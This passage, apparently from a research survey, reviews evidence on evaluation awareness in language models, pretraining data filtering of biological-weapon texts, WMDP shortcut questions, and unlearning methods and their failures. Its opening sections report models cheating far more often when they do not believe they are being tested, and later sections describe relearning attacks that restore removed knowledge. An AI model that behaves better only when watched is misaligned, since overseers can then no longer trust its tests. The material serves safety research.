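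Steering with random vectors helps to separate these explanations. Suppose misconduct rises from 2% to 6% when researchers suppress awareness, and from 2% to 5% when they add random vectors. Only one of the four percentage points would then be specific to awareness. This comparison requires the random vectors to disturb the model about as much as the real one does. Researchers usually give them the same length as the real vector, but *SteerCheck* (2026) argues that this isn't enough and matches them by their off-target effect, meaning how far they shift the model's predictions where the steering isn't supposed to matter. Its evidence concerns truthfulness and sycophancy, but the reasoning applies here too.

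*SteerCheck* also reverses the sign of the vector. If steering causes general damage, conduct should worsen in both directions. If awareness limits misconduct, suppressing awareness should increase misconduct and strengthening it should reduce misconduct. The test works only if the model misbehaves often enough without steering for a reduction to be visible.

Another approach is to change the prompt and leave the model's activations alone. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model trained to produce a marker when it treats a prompt as a test. Adding a sentence to the prompt that said this was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset, and steering with vectors worked less well. Saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect than denying the test, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested.

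peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used the opposite instruction. In a task that offers an obvious way to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. For Fable 5.1 the rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This is one environment and a few days' work, which peralice calls very tentative. Still, it shows a large change in conduct with no vector that could have damaged the model. If denying a test in the prompt and suppressing awareness by steering raised misconduct by similar amounts in the same scenarios, damage would be a much less likely explanation.

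If a model can detect steering, it has good reason to infer that it is in an experiment, so steering could create the suspicion it is meant to remove. *Steering Awareness* (2025) tested detection by injecting one concept while the prompt presented another as the topic. Detection was 70% at a low strength and 84% at a high one.

### Whether a suppressed concept returns

Subtracting a concept at one layer leaves the words that gave rise to it in the input. Attention heads in later layers can attend to those words again, so the concept might reappear there.

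This doesn't seem to have happened much in the Dallas example. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features, the features for Texas and for saying "Austin" became less active, and the answer changed. Some of the drop in activity was bound to happen, because their method holds activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer and only later layers can change in response. The changed answer is more convincing evidence because it depends on the whole model.

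Other results suggest that the layer and token position matter. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found that the rhyme word drives the coming rhyme until around layer 30, after which the line break does. If the rhyme were suppressed at the line break in layer 20, the rhyme word could presumably supply it again later. Heidari and colleagues found a similar pattern for test awareness in Nemotron3-49B. At the last token of the prompt, their direction separated tests from real conversations only in the earliest layers, but when they averaged over all the tokens, it also did so in the middle layers. Steering or measuring at the last token alone could therefore miss information the model still holds at other positions.

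Related features can also produce the same behaviour. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers steered GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with SAE directions for sycophancy and for scheming. Both raised evaluation awareness by similar amounts. If several concepts contribute to evaluation awareness, subtracting one may leave the others to sustain it. However, the experiment only strengthened these features, so it shows that each can raise awareness but not that a model falls back on one when another is suppressed.

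To find out whether a steered model still represents awareness, researchers would have to suppress it and then look for it again at every later layer and position. They would need to train new classifiers on the steered model's activations, because the information could be absent along the old direction but present along another. Finding it still wouldn't prove that the model uses it. Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme at the line break in many models, but only one of those models depended on that information.

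## Language models trained without hazardous biology texts

Steering leaves a model's knowledge in its weights, so the model may still use it in another way. Data filtering is meant to keep the knowledge out of the weights. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models from scratch with and without texts related to biological weapons. The filtered models had less of this knowledge, but they still scored well above chance on a standard multiple-choice test, largely on questions that can be answered from the options alone.

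The test was the biology part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a 2024 benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) notes that they draw on research papers from the PubMed database. They cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but harmless in itself, such as which viral vectors transfer genes efficiently. A high score doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon, which would take practical skills that the questions don't test. Researchers still rely on WMDP to judge removals. For example, *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026) treats lower accuracy on it as stronger forgetting.

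### Two filters

O'Brien and colleagues' models each have 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included more science and more examples of following instructions. To build the filter, the researchers had another model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers that WMDP's creators had marked as relevant. The resulting blocklist has 6,178 terms, such as "viral assembly" and "phage library". The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them.

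The strong filter removes every document flagged by the blocklist, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. The weak filter does the same in the main phase. In the final phase, it passes flagged documents to a small classifier and removes only those the classifier also labels relevant, which was 4.96% of documents. Both filters remove a lot of harmless text. On a sample of research papers and web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

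Filtering the training data did little damage to general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weakly filtered one 44.8% and the strongly filtered one 43.2%.

### Answering without the question

Suppose a test asks why an imaginary insect, the varn beetle, sits on dark stones at dawn:

- A. To find a mate
- B. To avoid birds
- C. Because dark stones warm up quickly, which helps the beetle reach the temperature it needs to fly
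- D. To drink dew

The answer is C. A model trained on texts about varn beetles can recall the answer, and a model that has learned only that insects need warmth to fly can work it out. A model that has learned no biology can still pick C because it is the longest and most detailed option.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option on WMDP's biology questions scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, had reported 42%, perhaps because they measured length or handled ties differently. They also noticed that options like "All of the above" are usually right. A small Google model, gemma-2b-it, chose "All of the above" even when it was listed first.

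An options-only test measures the combined effect of all such cues by showing the model the four options without the question. Farrell and colleagues wanted to study questions that gemma-2b-it knew the answers to, so they kept only the 172 that it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. Without the question, it still answered 39 of these correctly in all 24 orders, so even a consistently correct answer can come from the options alone.

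O'Brien and colleagues ran an options-only test on three larger models, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B, which scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their correct answers had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 179, so they must have been responding to many of the same cues. Llama 3.3 probably had not memorised the answers, because its reported training data end before WMDP came out.

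Such results also occur on benchmarks other than WMDP. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that every model tested scored well above chance when given only the answer options, and that GPT-5 reached 55.7% this way on a set of school science questions.

### Where the remaining score comes from

O'Brien and colleagues call the 405 questions shortcut questions and the other 868 robust questions. They scored their own models on both groups, this time with the question visible.

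| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

The weakly filtered model is 16.2 points above chance on the full test. The shortcut questions contribute

(56.79 − 25) × 405 / 1,273 ≈ 10.1 points

and the robust questions contribute the rest. Nearly two thirds of what looks like remaining knowledge therefore comes from less than a third of the questions. (The strong filter's row doesn't quite add up, since its scores on the two groups imply 39.3% overall.)

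Test-taking skill probably doesn't account for all 10.1 points. Filtering also lowered the score on the shortcut questions from 73.33% to 56.79%, which shouldn't have happened if a model only needed to compare the lengths of the options. Some cues probably take a little biology to use, such as noticing that only one option is a true statement.

The 33.87% score on the robust questions also needs explaining. The model got 294 of 868 questions right, where guessing would get about 217. The standard error for guessing is about 1.5 percentage points, so the score is about six standard errors above chance, which is too far to be luck.

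One possible explanation is that the filter missed some of the relevant knowledge. The blocklist let through about 2% of relevant documents, and a web page can state a fact without using two listed terms. But the strong filter removed nearly twice as many documents from the final phase as the weak one, and the model trained with it scored slightly higher on the robust questions. Documents missed in that phase are therefore probably not the main reason.

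A filter built from the papers that WMDP's makers supply for unlearning may also miss other texts that contain the answers. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, checked whether any longer word from each right answer occurs in those papers. They found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many matches are weak evidence that the papers teach the answer. Of the five cybersecurity matches they inspected, one was a real overlap in knowledge. In another, the answer mentioned a "special" character and the document happened to contain the word "specially". They estimate that the papers teach the answers to only 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions, though five examples are weak support for that estimate. The higher biology figure comes from the same crude method.

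General biology knowledge could also account for part of the score, as with the varn beetle. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), people rated 128 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 test harmless knowledge. A model that lost only the dangerous knowledge should still do well on those 20, so the realistic floor is about 30% instead of 25%. If the biology questions were similar, this would explain about half of the excess on the robust questions.

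Finally, the robust questions still contain cues. O'Brien and colleagues set a question aside only if all three models answered it correctly from the options alone, so a question that two of them got right stayed in. With the questions hidden, Llama 3.3 got 696 right, of which 405 were shortcut questions and 291 were among the 868 robust ones. Its 33.5% on the robust questions is almost exactly what the weakly filtered model scored with the questions shown. Llama 4 Scout got 28.7% on the same test, and OLMo 2 got 26.8%. These models are much larger than the filtered one and have more biology knowledge, so they can probably use cues in the options better. Running the filtered model on the robust questions with the question hidden would show how much of its score comes from cues.

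Less practice with multiple-choice tests doesn't seem to explain the filtered models' lower scores. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 more documents of multiple-choice questions, both improved by about two points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed the same.

### Scoring each answer separately

A cloze test prevents the model from comparing the options. The researchers give it only the question and calculate how probable each answer's text is as a continuation, adjusting for length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. In the beetle example, the model would never see the long answer next to the three short ones. O'Brien and colleagues removed 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "Both A and C" among the answers, leaving 1,076.

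| Model | Cloze score |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.34% |
| Strong filter | 24.44% |
| Weak filter | 26.77% |

Both filtered models score within about 1.3 standard errors of chance on this test. The weak filter removed 84% of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, compared with about half on the robust multiple-choice questions. This suggests that much of the filtered model's remaining ability depends on seeing the options side by side.

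But the cloze test is also less sensitive. The unfiltered model has the same biology knowledge in either format, yet its score drops from 43.20% on the robust questions to 36.34% on the cloze test. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72.43% on the full multiple-choice test and 46.28% on the cloze test. Gemma-3 4B beats the unfiltered model by eight points on the full test but only ties with it on the cloze test. Faint knowledge may be enough for a model to pick out a right answer that it would never have produced. The near-chance scores are therefore good evidence that the filtered models can't supply the answers themselves, but weaker evidence that they have no relevant knowledge.

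### Reading the answer from a supplied text

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of relevant papers, and told it to avoid making the right answer the longest. The models answered each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well.

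This fallback relies on the ability to read a scientific abstract, not on leftover knowledge of the subject. The filter was never meant to remove that ability, and a model without it would be useless for ordinary biology. The result matters because many AI systems can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could also use it without the model, so the model may add little. They also suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could let only vetted users connect it to a database of sensitive papers.

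Circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles the activations a model produces on harmful text, made the filtered models do badly even when the prompt contained the answer. But no tested model resisted an attacker who both trained it further on the relevant papers and supplied the abstract.

### Is the knowledge absent or hidden?

If a model has knowledge but has learned not to show it, a little further training often makes it show that knowledge again. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained their filtered models on the papers the filter was designed to exclude, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They note that earlier safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models with those safeguards.

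The researchers also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. This is particularly good evidence that the filtered models lacked the hazardous knowledge. Wikipedia text generally contains little of it, so any that reappeared would have had to come from the models themselves.

A model trained without hazardous biology texts can still learn the material through further training. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which wouldn't stop a determined attacker who had the right texts. O'Brien and colleagues think getting those texts would be harder. The WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and they are only a harmless substitute for hazardous material.

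Slow relearning doesn't always mean that a model is ignorant, because training can make a model harder to teach than one that has never seen the material. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered data while also pushing down the probability of medical texts throughout training. At one billion weights, such a model needed over 20 times as many tokens of further training as one trained only on filtered data to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had no training of this kind, so ignorance remains the simplest explanation for their resistance.

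Models trained without texts on a subject can still recognize that subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models trained on filtered data could tell whether a text belonged to the filtered subject almost as well as an unfiltered model could, and the difference shrank as the models grew. This helps developers who want the model to refuse questions on the subject, but it also means the model has some sense of which terms belong together, which might help it guess. Filtering seems to remove more of the knowledge itself from larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites tests on models of up to 1.8 billion weights in which filtering lowered performance on the filtered subject more in the larger ones.

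Filtering may work only for precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. It was only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests than an unfiltered version, and it was more likely than that version to comply when given a few examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to be rude or willing to go along with requests from almost any text, whereas a specific laboratory fact appears in few documents.

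### When a rising score isn't returning knowledge

Multiple-choice scores can also mislead researchers trying to recover knowledge. In another attack, O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the filtered models' activations that made the models answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes to the test questions. The attack worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed on the cloze test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

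Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found a hint of the same problem. They made a model unlearn cybersecurity facts, then trained it on other facts from the same field to see whether the unlearned ones would return. Accuracy rose on 21 of the questions they analysed. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of those, compared with one of the other seven questions (14%). The sample is far too small to settle anything, but some of the apparent recovery may have been better guessing.

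O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false facts, reasoning that a model with wrong beliefs about a subject might be even harder to retrain than one with none. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the relevant papers in two ways. One version swapped names, numbers and technical terms for wrong ones that a non-expert wouldn't notice. In a sample passage, a bacterium grows in small, orange, "square" colonies. The other version replaced the dangerous content with constant references to high-school cell biology. The researchers then mixed these documents into the final phase of training.

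On multiple-choice questions, the false documents made the filtered models slightly slower to learn the real material later. On the other tests, they raised scores more often than they lowered them. Incorrect biology shouldn't teach a model correct biology, so O'Brien and colleagues guess that the documents familiarised the models with the field's vocabulary and concepts, which helped the models exploit cues in the tests. They also suspect that the models never came to believe the false claims, because Claude rewrote each document separately and the errors weren't consistent with one another.

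The guess about cues is plausible but untested. It also doesn't easily explain the cloze test results, since that test is supposed to remove most of the cues that come from comparing options. Perhaps familiar vocabulary makes a plausible answer more probable even when the model scores it alone. An options-only test before and after training on the false documents would help check the guess about cues for the multiple-choice scores.

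### Can a benchmark be cleaned?

Removing the questions that one model can guess from the answer options may leave many that other models can still guess. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested this kind of filtering on 11,990 questions from Ukraine's official exam for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options, in eight random orders, and Ovcharov removed every question it got right at least five times. With the question still hidden, Haiku scored 0.204 on the remaining 8,128 questions, below the chance level of 0.25, but GPT-5.6 scored 0.515 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.493.

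Length explains very little here, since picking the longest option scores only 0.278 on the full exam. The options are complete statements about the law, and a strong model can apparently recognise the one that is legally sound. That takes legal knowledge, so a model that scores high on the options alone may still know something about the subject, but we can't tell from the test whether it could answer the question.

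Most of the weaker models scored no higher than their preference for certain answer positions would predict. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.292, but it answered "A" 92% of the time and A is correct more often than the other letters, so its score is weak evidence that it used cues. Ovcharov therefore subtracts the score each model would get from its position preference alone, which leaves GPT-5.6 with an excess of 0.265 and Llama with 0.005.

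Ovcharov's cleaned exam failed against models stronger than the one that cleaned it. This is less of a worry for the original Deep Ignorance results, because O'Brien and colleagues cleaned their questions with three models that were all much larger than the ones they were testing. But someone who uses the same 868 questions on a newer, stronger model can't assume that they are still hard to guess.

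A stricter rule would catch more shortcut questions but would also discard sound ones. *BenchMarker* (2026) identifies shortcut questions by a majority vote of three models, whereas O'Brien and colleagues required all three to agree. Dropping every question that any of the three guessed correctly would have removed at least 387 of the 868 robust questions. Many of those would be sound, because a model guessing at random is right a quarter of the time. Repeating each question with the options in different orders, as Ovcharov did, makes lucky guesses easier to spot.

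Cleaning can also introduce new cues. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) examined GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of the common-sense test HellaSwag. Models that were prompted with only the options did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but a model trained on the options reached 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. Ovcharov had a similar problem when he replaced wrong options with right answers from other questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's options-only score fell from 0.386 to 0.168, so far below chance that a model could score higher by avoiding the option that looked best.

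LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, was the only exam whose answer options didn't help a model guess the answer. With the question hidden, GPT-5.6 scored 0.228 on its four-option questions, where chance is 0.25. Those questions list several statements, and the options only refer to them, as in "i and iii". The varn beetle question could take the same form, with the four explanations numbered in the question and options such as "ii and iv". A model that saw only those options would have no long answer to pick. If it saw the whole question, though, the detailed explanation would still stand out, so a right answer wouldn't necessarily reflect knowledge of beetles.

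## What language models say after unlearning

A developer who finds a problem in a finished model can no longer filter its training data, so they usually turn to unlearning. Most unlearning methods don't specify what the model should say in place of the old answer, but much of what it says is still predictable from their formulas.

### Three methods and what they leave open

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, set out the forget terms of several common methods, including the three below.

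Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. For a question x and an answer y that the model should lose, it minimises

log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives that answer. This quantity has no lowest value. It keeps falling as the probability approaches zero, so the training keeps pushing after the answer has gone.

The formula mentions no other answer, but lowering one probability affects the rest. If training could adjust the logits directly, a step of size η would change them by

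- −η × (1 − its probability) for the answer to forget
- +η × its probability for any other answer

Unlearning an answer raises the probability of every alternative, and the most likely alternative gains the most, so the model should switch to its second choice at first. Because the training never stops pushing the answer's probability down, a long run should also damage whatever the model uses for both that answer and the rest of its language.

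Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits the push. It minimises

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and β is a setting. This can't fall below zero. Differentiating it gives the same push as gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). That factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer fades. With β at 0.5, it is down to 0.18 once the answer is a hundred times less likely than before. The model should stay fluent for longer, but NPO doesn't choose a replacement either, so the second choice should still win.

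RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the model's activations at one layer. On forget texts it minimises

‖h − c·u‖²

where h is the activation vector, u is a fixed random direction and c sets the length. On retain texts it keeps h close to its original value. No word appears in either formula. On a forgotten subject, later layers receive a vector that has little to do with the question, so the reply should be unrelated or garbled rather than a near miss.

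### Repeated words

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, compared gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Researchers first train a model on all 200, then try to make it forget some, in this case 20. Because the authors don't exist, a model retrained without those 20 can't know about them from elsewhere.

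After gradient ascent, a small Llama model answered a question about the professions of one author's parents by repeating the word "always". This counted as a perfect success on the standard measures, because the probability of the right answer and the word overlap with it were both zero.

The collapse depends on how much training the method gets. In the *BLADE* experiments, gradient ascent with 40 questions to forget left accuracy on the other authors and on general facts at 0.596, about the same as in a retrained model, but the answers the model was meant to forget still had an average probability of 0.477. With 200 questions, accuracy fell to 0.008, and with 400 it fell to zero.

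### Why paraphrases survive

NPO produced a different failure. Before unlearning, the model said that one author typically writes in English to reach a global audience. Afterwards, it said, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original sentence dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, and the word overlap dropped from 1.00 to 0.20.

For example, suppose a model has only four possible replies to a question about the Colosseum, and gradient ascent with η = 1 changes their logits by the amounts given above.

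| Reply | Before | After 1 step | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is in Rome" (to forget) | 70% | 60% | 2% |
| "You'll find it in Rome" | 20% | 28% | 91% |
| "It is in Athens" | 8% | 10% | 6% |
| "Always always always" | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Deleting the first reply and sharing its probability proportionally among the other replies would have raised the paraphrase to 67%. It reaches 91% instead because it is the most likely alternative at every step, so it gains the most each time. A test of the original sentence would show almost total forgetting, but the model now names Rome 93% of the time, up from 90%.

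The example leaves out that a real model's replies share weights, so training against one sentence also weakens similar ones. To see what happens in practice, Li and colleagues sampled many replies from the original model and sorted them by probability. Another language model judged the top 20% to be closest in meaning to the original answers. Early in training, both gradient ascent and NPO made these replies more likely, which the researchers call the squeezing effect. Gradient ascent later destroyed them along with everything else, while under NPO they stayed likely.

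A model that knew nothing about the author could easily guess "English", so that example proves little by itself. The comparison with a retrained model is better evidence. NPO's answers were considerably closer in meaning to the originals than the retrained model's.

Li and colleagues propose unlearning the model's own most likely words or replies along with the original answer. For the small model and 20 authors, this scored 0.61 on a combined measure of forgetting and general ability, compared with 0.58 for NPO and 0.64 for the retrained model. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) object that someone then has to decide which related answers to include, and that a poor choice harms both the forgetting and the knowledge worth keeping.

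### Asking the same question many times

Most unlearning tests take the likeliest token at every step, which gives one fixed answer per question. Chatbots usually sample, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Reisizadeh and colleagues measure how much the most revealing of k sampled answers gives away. If each answer either leaks the fact or doesn't, and leaks it with probability q, then the chance of at least one leak is

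1 − (1 − q)^k

A fact that appears in 1% of answers has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 128.

They sampled 200 answers to each TOFU question about the forgotten authors and used a language model to check whether each one implied the correct answer. The table gives the average chance of at least one such leak.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
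| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| Retrained without the authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting looks too strong. The retrained model, which had no data about these authors, still "leaked" 62.2% of the answers in 128 attempts, presumably through lucky guesses or a lenient checker. NPO leaked about 12 points more, and only that difference is evidence of remaining knowledge. The same thing happened with news articles. Asked 64 times for the new number of a bus route that used to be 666, a model retrained without the article also gave the correct answer, 669, at least once.

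RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples answers during unlearning and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. Its 4.1% is far below what a model would get if it just didn't know the answers. Either the model no longer makes proper guesses or it has learned to avoid the right answers.

Average leak rates can hide answers that leak only when a model samples. After unlearning with NPO, a model leaked 19.0% of the answers when it always chose the most likely token, and 20.5% on average when it sampled. But 10.7% of samples leaked the answer to questions that had seemed safe when the model chose the most likely token, while only 62.4% did for questions that had leaked that way.

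Sampling one unlikely token can be enough for an unlearned model to produce the rest of a forgotten answer. In two answers that leaked the forgotten price of a driving test, £45.50, the model gave the first digit an average probability of only 18%, but after writing "£45.5" it gave the final zero 86%. Restricting the sampler to the most likely tokens helps. On TOFU, leakage then barely rose with more attempts, though anyone who has the weights can remove the restriction.

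### Choosing "I don't know"

Reisizadeh and colleagues also added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the WMDP biology questions. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time. That rose to 62.5% after unlearning with RMU and 94.2% after unlearning with NPO.

Neither objective teaches these models to admit ignorance, though they may appear to have learned it. The test compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option. NPO makes biological answers less probable, and the fifth option is the only one without biology, so it can rank highest without becoming more probable itself.

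The free-form answers support this reading. The NPO model produced gibberish when asked to reply in its own words. In one reply, it put strings of slashes and asterisks where the key terms should have been. It answered a question about contaminated peanuts with broken tokens, followed by a request to write a product description for a kitchen appliance. The model preferred "I don't know" when someone supplied it, but didn't fall back on it when answering in its own words.

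RMU's free-form answers leaked almost nothing under cautious sampling but clearly more under freer sampling. In one case the model chose a wrong option, which would have counted as forgetting on a multiple-choice test, but its explanation included part of the right answer.

### Facts with many connections

A model that stops giving the right answer may give a wrong one, invent something or become incoherent. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) therefore used language models, calibrated against human ratings, to sort answers into three groups: correct recall, plausible but incorrect content, and hallucination. Hallucination covers fabricated, unrelated and incoherent answers.

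The researchers used four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters and prompts about Harry Potter and US senators from 2000 to 2010. They compared two unlearning methods. WHP, first used on Harry Potter, trains a model to continue prompts about the subject with generic text. GA+KL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output on other material.

To measure how closely a prompt's subject is tied to other facts, Shah and colleagues built a network of people, places and things that appear together in the source texts. A prompt's score is the sum, over everything it names, of

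number of mentions × 0.85^(steps to the nearest central figure)

A prompt that names Harry once, along with someone two steps from any central character, scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72. The next table shows how a higher score changes the log-odds of recall and of hallucination, holding other factors such as model size and phrasing constant.

| Model | Effect on recall | Effect on hallucination |
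|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.89 | −0.87 |
| After WHP | +0.27 | −0.24 |
| After GA+KL | −0.57 | +0.58 |

In the original models, well-connected prompts get more correct answers and fewer hallucinations. WHP weakens both links, and GA+KL reverses them. The simple correlation between score and recall turned negative after GA+KL in all eight combinations of model and subject, though it was modest (−0.14 to −0.25). Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent repeatedly changes those weights.

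They then rewrote prompts to raise or lower the score without changing the question, for example by replacing "the legislation" with the name of the bill. Raising the score increased recall from 11% to 69% after WHP but cut recall from 13% to 4% after GA+KL. They take this as proof that the connections cause the effect. But naming the bill also supplies a clue, which could explain the WHP result.

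The GA+KL results are also inconsistent. Before any rewriting, prompts with high scores had 37% recall and those with low scores had 13%, although a negative link should give high-scoring prompts lower recall. Phrasing a question as an appeal to authority also increased recall after GA+KL in all eight combinations, even though this phrasing had the highest average score of the four. The negative link may hold among prompts with the same phrasing, but developers can't yet use it to predict which questions will leak.

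Shah and colleagues describe the hallucinations after GA+KL as confident fabrications. Some of the increase in hallucinations could be gibberish, though, because their category includes incoherent text, which gradient ascent is known to produce.

### Failures on ordinary questions

Unlearning can also damage answers that nobody meant to change. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) tested RMU on biology texts and three other methods on 50 harmful samples about subjects such as weapons and drug abuse. One of the three, LLMU, combines gradient ascent with training on irrelevant replies.

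The researchers took keywords from the forget sets and generated harmless questions about them. If a text explained how to mix an explosive, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or meaningless answer. Before unlearning, none of the answers received a 1.

| Method | Keyword questions graded 1 | Searched questions graded 1 | MMLU before and after |
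|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.2% |
| GA+KL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.6% |
| NPO | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5%, 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5%, 57.4% |

Someone looking only at the MMLU scores would have thought little had changed. MMLU is multiple choice, so a model that no longer writes coherent answers can still score about the same.

The searched questions came from a model that Ko and colleagues trained to find failures. The model earned the highest reward when a valid question got a gibberish answer, and the researchers kept only questions that had earned that reward. The high failure rates therefore result from how the questions were selected. RMU failed on 74 of 75 (98.7%), which shows that such questions exist but not how often a user would come across one. The keyword questions are fairer evidence because the researchers wrote them without looking at the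 unlearned models. RMU failed on 48 of those 105.

The search was also meant to reach subjects far from the forget set. For RMU it may not have reached them, since its questions were about as varied as the keyword questions, and Ko and colleagues suspect that it stayed near biology. The model failed on one question about how virology relates to other sciences, such as molecular biology and medicine. That failure fits RMU's objective, which could easily disrupt the model's handling of any text whose activations resemble those of the forget set.

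The damage was hard to repair. Training the LLMU model to match the original model's answers to the failed questions left none of those questions with a 1, but it raised harmful answers on the forget set from zero to 90%. Ordinary training on the original answers raised them to 10%. Adding failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again from the start kept harmful answers at zero, but each of three rounds produced a model with new failures, and at least 87% of the newly searched questions got a 1.

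### What should the model say instead?

The usual standard for unlearning is a model retrained without the forget set, and that model makes up answers. When Reisizadeh and colleagues asked one to name a TOFU author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date, it gave the wrong name, "Amos Golan". The NPO model gave the same name under cautious sampling. This is excellent unlearning by the usual standard, but it would misinform a user.

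A model's fluent but invented answers can do harm when people act on them. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name and wait for someone to install it. The paper cites Tan and colleagues, who describe a dilemma: aggressive unlearning damages the model, while cautious unlearning leaves it to fill the gap with new fabrications. They propose training the model to give a safe reply, such as "I'm not sure".

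Spracklen and colleagues instead specify a better replacement. Their method applies NPO to the tokens of invented package names, reinforces those of real ones, and keeps the surrounding text close to the original model's output. It also keeps varying the prompts to find more invented names. The rate of invented packages fell by 88%, while scores on standard coding tests held up. This works because a program can look up whether a package exists, whereas a private person's address has no correct substitute that a developer could reinforce.

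A refusal at least avoids misinforming anyone. Yang and colleagues argue for combining it with deletion, because deletion alone leaves the replacement unconstrained and refusal alone leaves the knowledge for a clever prompt to reach. Their method calculates a number called the energy from the logits z:

energy = −T × log(sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens)

Energy is a score computed from the model's logits and a temperature setting. The method treats low energy as a sign that the model has a confident answer. Training separates the energies of forgotten and retained questions, and the system refuses when a question's energy is on the forgotten side. But adding the same number to every logit changes the energy without changing any probability, so high energy alone can't prove that the answer is gone.

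*BLADE* aims for something close to random output. For each token of a forgotten answer it minimises

max(0, 0.7 × log V − H)

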